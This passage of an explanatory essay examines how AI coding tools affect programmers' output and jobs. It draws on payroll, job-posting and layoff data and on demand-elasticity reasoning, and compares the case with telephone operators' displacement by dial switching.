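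The amount of code has risen abruptly in some cases. Anthropic's output per person was 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after that. The Codex data show a sharp rise over the same winter. Demirer and colleagues also found that the effects of AI tools on GitHub followed the release dates of major models. None of the studies found a comparable jump in finished software, because the work of reviewing, testing and deciding what to build held back most of the increase.

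That protection could disappear quickly if AI became good enough to do the reviewing. According to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026), Chen and Stratton expect much of the bottleneck to ease if AI code gets better and needs less checking, though they see no sign of this in their data yet. Anthropic may be further along. It estimates that an automatic Claude review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website.

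Suppose a programmer spends 40% of their time coding, 30% reviewing and testing, and 30% deciding what to build. If coding took no time, their output would rise to 1 / 0.6 ≈ 1.7 times its old level. If reviewing and testing also took no time, it would rise to 1 / 0.3 ≈ 3.3 times. The second step adds about two and a half times as much output as the first, although it saves fewer of the original hours. A model that programmers could trust without checking might therefore raise their output more suddenly than all the coding tools before it, even if it wrote code no faster.

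## What has happened to programmers' jobs

When programmers get more done, their employers can order more software or pay fewer people. By late 2026 US employers had largely kept the programmers they had and hired fewer beginners. Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen about 20% since 2024, according to Stanford research cited in International Business Times' *How Many US Programmer Jobs Has AI Replaced in 2026?*

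### Young workers in the payroll records

The most detailed Stanford study covers young workers in all occupations. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which handles payroll for more than 26 million US workers. They counted full-time employees at a fixed set of ADP's client firms, between 3.5 and 5 million people a month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do.

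Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose about 10% in the other three. If the exposed occupations had kept pace, every 100 young jobs in them would have become 110. Instead there were 89:

(110 − 89) / 110 ≈ 19%

Unlike the 20% for young developers, this 19% is a shortfall relative to other young workers and covers every highly exposed occupation, including customer service.

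Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Among people aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups of occupations grew by about 10%. Across all ages, employment grew 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations and 6% in the whole sample. The shortfall for young workers widened steadily, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.

Employers created the gap by hiring fewer young people. The rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs fell at least as much in exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. Base pay hardly changed.

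The best evidence that AI contributed to the fall in young people's employment comes from data on how people use Claude. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand whole tasks over to Claude, but showed no similar pattern in occupations where they mostly use it to help with tasks they still do themselves. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces textbook knowledge, which is most of what beginners have to offer, more easily than knowledge that comes from experience.

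### Interest rates, overhiring and education

US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Higher rates make it more expensive to pay for growth, so they could have slowed hiring even without AI. To test this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the least exposed fifth. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth fell by 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed, and by 17.8 points after they adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates.

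The adjustment is imperfect because it relies on how occupations responded to interest rates before 2020 and mostly captures effects on industries that make goods, so it may miss what happened to software companies in 2022. But the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked, which is hard to explain by interest rates alone.

Technology companies also hired far too many people during the pandemic and may have been correcting that mistake. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out computer occupations, their estimate hardly changed, and leaving out technology firms made it only slightly smaller. This is good evidence that the decline isn't confined to technology. But a calculation that leaves out programmers can't show why they lost ground, so overhiring could still explain much of their decline.

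Two other checks somewhat weaken the case that AI is responsible. Exposed occupations usually require a degree, and adjusting for education cuts the 18-point gap to about 9. Either figure could be right, because AI may be replacing exactly the kind of knowledge that people acquire at college. Also, young people's relative employment in exposed occupations rose by about 13 points between 2018–2019 and mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the pandemic boom, which leaves about 17 points that could be due to AI or other causes.

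The ADP sample may exaggerate the national pattern too. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13 points in the ADP data but only about 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. But in professional, information and financial services, the two gaps were similar, at 23 and 21 points. Many programmers work in those industries, so the ADP figures are probably a better guide to programming than to the economy as a whole.

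The evidence is weaker for programmers as a whole. ADP Research found that the US employed fewer software developers in January 2024 than six years earlier, and took this as an early effect of technology. But coding agents barely existed then, so they can't have been the cause. A later study by Federal Reserve economists found that programmers' employment was still growing, though about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, point out that this study can't count people who left jobs to work for themselves. If the estimate is right, the effect is large but slow. Three years at that pace would leave the US with roughly 170,000 fewer programming jobs than it would otherwise have had, on a base of 1.8 million.

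### A boom, a bust and a partial recovery

Job postings respond faster than employment because employers can stop advertising in a day. FRED's *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States* reproduces an index of US postings for software developers published by the job site Indeed. The index is seasonally adjusted and equals 100 on 1 February 2020, just before the pandemic.

| Date | Software postings index |
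|---|---|
| 2022 peak | 233.8 |
| May 2025 low | 61.1 |
| 1 May 2026 | 72.1 |
| October 2026 | 78.1 |

Software job postings have risen 28% from their low but are still only a third of their peak. Most of the fall came before coding agents were very useful. In February 2025, the month Anthropic launched its agent Claude Code, software postings were already about 35% below their level of five years earlier, while postings for all jobs were 10% above theirs. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* (2025) shows that software had a bigger boom and bust than any other field. Later that year, Indeed economist Laura Ullrich partly blamed weak technology hiring on overstaffing after the pandemic, according to CIO Dive.

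Then, as the agents improved, demand for programmers recovered. Indeed Hiring Lab found that software postings rose almost 15% from the launch of Claude Code to June 2026, while postings for all jobs fell 7%. The occupations most exposed to AI had generally lost the most postings since 2022, but they generally gained the most over the year to May 2026. If agents had been replacing programmers quickly, one would expect software postings to have fallen relative to other jobs. Interest rates and budgets were also changing, so the recovery doesn't show that agents create jobs, but it does make it unlikely that they eliminated a great many in that period.

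Beginners benefited least from the increase in software postings over that year. Senior roles accounted for 71% of the increase, which fits the payroll data. Jobs with AI in the title accounted for 37%, and some postings belong to both groups.

Job postings can rise or fall without a matching change in employment, though. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that generative AI leads employers to post more jobs they don't intend to fill. The index also doesn't measure how many people already have jobs. If fewer programmers leave, a company can maintain its staff with far fewer postings.

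According to International Business Times, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment of computer programmers, narrowly defined as people who write code to others' designs, to fall 7% between 2025 and 2035. It gives automation, including AI, as one reason. It expects the much larger group of software developers to keep growing. The projected decline for programmers averages less than 1% a year, but projections like these are little help in judging the chance of an abrupt change.

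### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Nobody officially counts the jobs that AI has eliminated. The figure in most headlines comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs and tracks announced layoffs and the reasons employers give for them. From January to October 2026, employers cited AI for 121,401 job cuts, about 20% of all announced cuts. In all of 2025, they cited it for 54,836.

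The tally covers every industry, so it includes people who weren't programmers. Even if all 121,401 had been US programmers, they would have made up about 7% of the occupation. The tally also leaves out jobs that employers quietly decided not to fill, and the payroll data suggest that this reduced hiring is the main way AI has affected programmers so far.

Challenger records the reasons employers give for job cuts and doesn't check whether AI took over the work. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, has said that companies are moving money from salaries to AI even where AI isn't doing the job. A company that fires 100 people to pay for data centers can truthfully cite AI as the reason, although AI hasn't replaced them. The monthly figures are also erratic. Employers cited AI for 38,579 cuts in May but only 1,265 in October. AI didn't become less capable between those months, so much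 of the change must come from which companies were cutting staff and how they explained it.

Narayanan and Kapoor looked into several of the best-known layoffs attributed to AI. When the payments company Block cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026, its founder, Jack Dorsey, cited AI. But Block had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. Snap's chief executive gave AI as the main reason for cutting about 1,000 jobs in April, but the cuts followed an activist investor's campaign for lower costs. When the software company Intuit cut 3,000 jobs in May, the press blamed AI, but its chief executive said AI had nothing to do with it. In a survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 59% of US hiring managers said they emphasize AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because people react better to it than to financial trouble.

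Since March 2025, the form New York requires companies to file for mass layoffs has included a box to tick if AI was a cause. More than 160 companies filed the form in the first year, and none ticked the box. By late May 2026, one had, the coffee company Nespresso, for 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers on the forms. The true number is probably higher, since companies may not want to admit to a state agency that AI contributed to layoffs. Still, these filings contrast sharply with what companies tell investors.

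Employers may also cut jobs before AI can do the work. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives, 21% said they had made large staff cuts because they expected AI to take over work, while only 2% had done so because of AI they were already using. If enough executives believed that algorithmic efficiency had jumped, programmers could suddenly lose jobs even if it hadn't, though some of those companies would have to hire people back.

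### When higher output costs jobs

Suppose 1,000 programmers make all the software that customers buy, and their pay is the only cost. AI then doubles each programmer's output. Software now costs half as much to make, and its price also halves if companies pass on the whole saving.

What happens to jobs depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If ε stays constant, halving the price multiplies purchases by 2^ε. Each programmer produces twice as much, so

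programmers needed = 1,000 × 2^ε / 2

When ε is 0.5, customers buy 1.41 times as much software, which takes 707 programmers. When ε is 1, purchases double along with output per programmer, and all 1,000 programmers keep their jobs. When ε is 1.5, customers buy 2.83 times as much, which takes 1,414 programmers.

Narayanan and Kapoor believe that the elasticity ε is high for software. The number of US programmers grew from almost none around 1950 to millions today, even though each became far more productive. A modern car runs on roughly a hundred million lines of code. Farming jobs, by contrast, fell as productivity rose, because people can eat only so much. This history makes a high elasticity plausible but doesn't measure it. Demand for software also grew because computers became cheaper and more widespread, which would have created programming jobs even if software had never become cheaper.

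The threshold of 1 also applies only if the price falls by the same percentage as the cost of programming. If programmers' pay makes up half the price, doubling their output lowers the price by a quarter. To keep all 1,000 employed, customers would have to buy twice as much, which requires an ε of about 2.4 (ln 2 / ln(4/3)). If companies keep the savings as profit, the price doesn't fall, and 500 programmers are enough.

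The speed of the change also matters, because customers need time to think of new uses for cheap software and find money for them. If output doubled within months, employers might need fewer programmers at first, even if they needed more a few years later. Employers can absorb a slow change much more easily. One that needs only 707 of its 1,000 programmers, and loses 10% a year to ordinary turnover, can make the cut in a little over three years by not replacing programmers who leave. Nobody is fired, but people who would have been hired lose out, as has happened to young workers since 2022. To make the same cut in six months, the employer would have to fire most of the 293 programmers it no longer needs.

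### When AI can do the whole job

The example changes once AI can work without the programmer. The next table assumes that AI does part of the work for almost nothing and that the price stays proportional to the work left for people.

| Share of the work AI does | Programmers needed if ε = 0.5 | Programmers needed if ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 707 | 1,414 |
| 90% | 316 | 3,162 |
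| 100% | 0 | 0 |

With elastic demand, employment more than triples while AI takes over nine-tenths of the work, then falls to zero when AI takes over the rest. Tripling is an overestimate, because AI costs something to run and demand is unlikely to stay so elastic when the price falls by 90%. But employment would still rise and then fall to zero, because cheaper software can create jobs for programmers only while every piece of software needs some human work.

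Growing employment is therefore weak evidence that programmers' jobs will be safe later. In the last column, the profession is booming when AI can do 90% of the work.

Some programmers would keep their jobs even then, because there might be too few chips to replace everyone at once, and some customers or laws might require a human programmer. The others would have to compete on price with AI that would probably cost far less.

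### Deciding and delivering

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think AI will reach the last row of that table. They divide software work into three layers: deciding what to build, building it, and delivering it, which includes testing, maintenance and taking responsibility for the result. AI has already taken over much of the middle layer. Coding was always only part of the job (between 9% and 61% of developers' time, depending on the study), so they expect that even instant, perfect coding would now change little.

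They give different reasons for the other two layers. Deciding requires knowledge of users, markets and the company's priorities. AI will be able to make more of these decisions, but once it can make one, every competitor can use it to make that decision equally well, so companies will compete on harder decisions that still need people. Delivery needs someone to take responsibility. AI is still too unreliable for companies to ship important software that nobody understands. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even if AI becomes reliable, society can keep people accountable through laws and professional norms.

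They also doubt that lawyers or accountants will use AI to write their own software and leave programmers with nothing to do. People once hoped that the programming languages FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL would let non-programmers write their own software, but each time the hard part turned out to be judgment rather than the language.

In 2025 Dario Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, according to a Fortune report that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite. The losses in the payroll data also fell first on entry-level workers, but the 19% shortfall that built up over three and a half years is much smaller than the loss he warned of.

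Narayanan and Kapoor's description fits the evidence up to 2026 well, including the small rise in finished software despite the large increase in new code. Their prediction is much less certain, because more reliable models would reduce the delivery-layer work that exists only because AI makes mistakes.

Accountability also doesn't require many people. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the programmer of the future to a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the lifting. But one crane operator lifts as much as a large crew of laborers. If one engineer can be accountable for the work of fifty agents, programmers' jobs depend on customers wanting far more software.

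The argument about decisions assumes that there will always be harder decisions that people make better than AI. That may stay true for a long time, but nobody has shown that it must. If it stops being true, programmers' jobs would depend on law and custom, and a company that needed fewer people would have a strong reason to challenge both. Evidence from 2026 can't settle this, because no model could yet do the whole job. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect some programmers' careers to be rocky even if total demand doesn't fall.

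### Telephone operators

Telephone operators were a large occupation that lost its work almost overnight. In 1920 they made up about 2% of the female workforce in the US, and the job was one of the most common among young women. Callers told an operator whom they wanted to reach, and she connected them by plugging wires into a switchboard. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T converted over half of its telephone network to dial telephones and mechanical switches, which let callers make local connections themselves.

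In each place, after two or three years of preparation, workers cut the wires to the old switchboard and connected the new machine within a few minutes. Smaller cities usually converted all at once, so Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, focused on 2,846 cities of up to 100,000 people. They compared the 261 that had converted by 1940 with the others. When a city converted, the number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%. The operators who remained handled long-distance calls, inquiries and emergencies.

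Feigenbaum and Gross then traced what happened to the women who were already operators. The women were hard to trace because most changed their names when they married, so the researchers used family trees from a genealogy website to find about 27,000 operators in the next census, ten years later. They compared each operator with similar working women from the same neighborhood.

Operators in cities that had converted were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators, about a third below the usual rate. Few had moved to other jobs in the telephone industry. Those who had been over 25 were also about 7 points less likely to be working at all, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations. The effects would have been larger if operators had typically stayed in the job longer, but up to 40% left each year anyway, and many women stopped working as they got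 older.

Girls who grew up after the change did much better. They were just as likely to find work as those in cities that still had operators, and Feigenbaum and Gross found no evidence that local wages fell. More of them became typists and secretaries, and some took lower-paid work such as serving food. Much of the growth in secretarial jobs came in industries that hadn't employed secretaries before. The recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and in places where the Great Depression had reduced demand.

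A local economy can absorb the sudden loss of a common job, but the people who held it may not recover. Since 2022 the burden has fallen on beginning programmers, because employers have had time to adjust by hiring less. If programmers were replaced suddenly, experienced ones would probably suffer too, and they have spent longer learning their trade than most operators had. They might also have fewer other jobs to move to. The generation after the operators found office work that machines of the time couldn't do, but an AI that could do a programmer's whole job could probably do a lot of other office work as well.

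### Why the dial took so long

Almon Strowger invented mechanical telephone switching in 1889. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in 1919, and 32% of its telephones had dials by 1930 and 60% by 1940. The company replaced its last local operators in 1978. But in the first decade of automation, the number of operators in the telephone industry rose from about 135,000 in 1920 to 182,000 in 1930, because telephone use was growing so fast.

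In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (2021), Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the delay partly to how much operators did besides connecting calls. Operators also timed calls for billing, helped confused callers and dealt with emergencies, and AT&T had designed its equipment, prices and directories around them. Before replacing them, the company had to find other ways to do this work, persuade regulators, and teach the public to dial. Telephone numbers also had to change, because callers were used to asking for an exchange by name and couldn't enter a name on a dial that had only numbers. Printing letters next to the numbers solved this problem.

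The other cause was cost. The number of possible connections grows with roughly the square of the number of subscribers, so 45,000 subscribers have about a billion. Large cities therefore needed ever more operators for each new customer, and machines paid for themselves there first. Operators coped well in small towns, and AT&T had little reason to replace them until the machines improved or the town grew. The Depression and the Second World War further slowed the switch to machines.

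The second obstacle is much smaller for AI. Nobody has to install a machine in each town, and a small company can use the same model as a large one on the day it comes out. If the chips are already running, a new model could reach most employers within weeks, whereas the dial took almost sixty years.

The first obstacle remains. Programmers also do many things outside their job description, such as remembering why a system works the way it does or noticing that a customer has asked for the wrong thing. A company that replaced them would need other ways to do this work. Some would find them quickly, particularly new companies that had never organized their work around programmers. A bank with forty years of software might need much longer, even if the model were ready.
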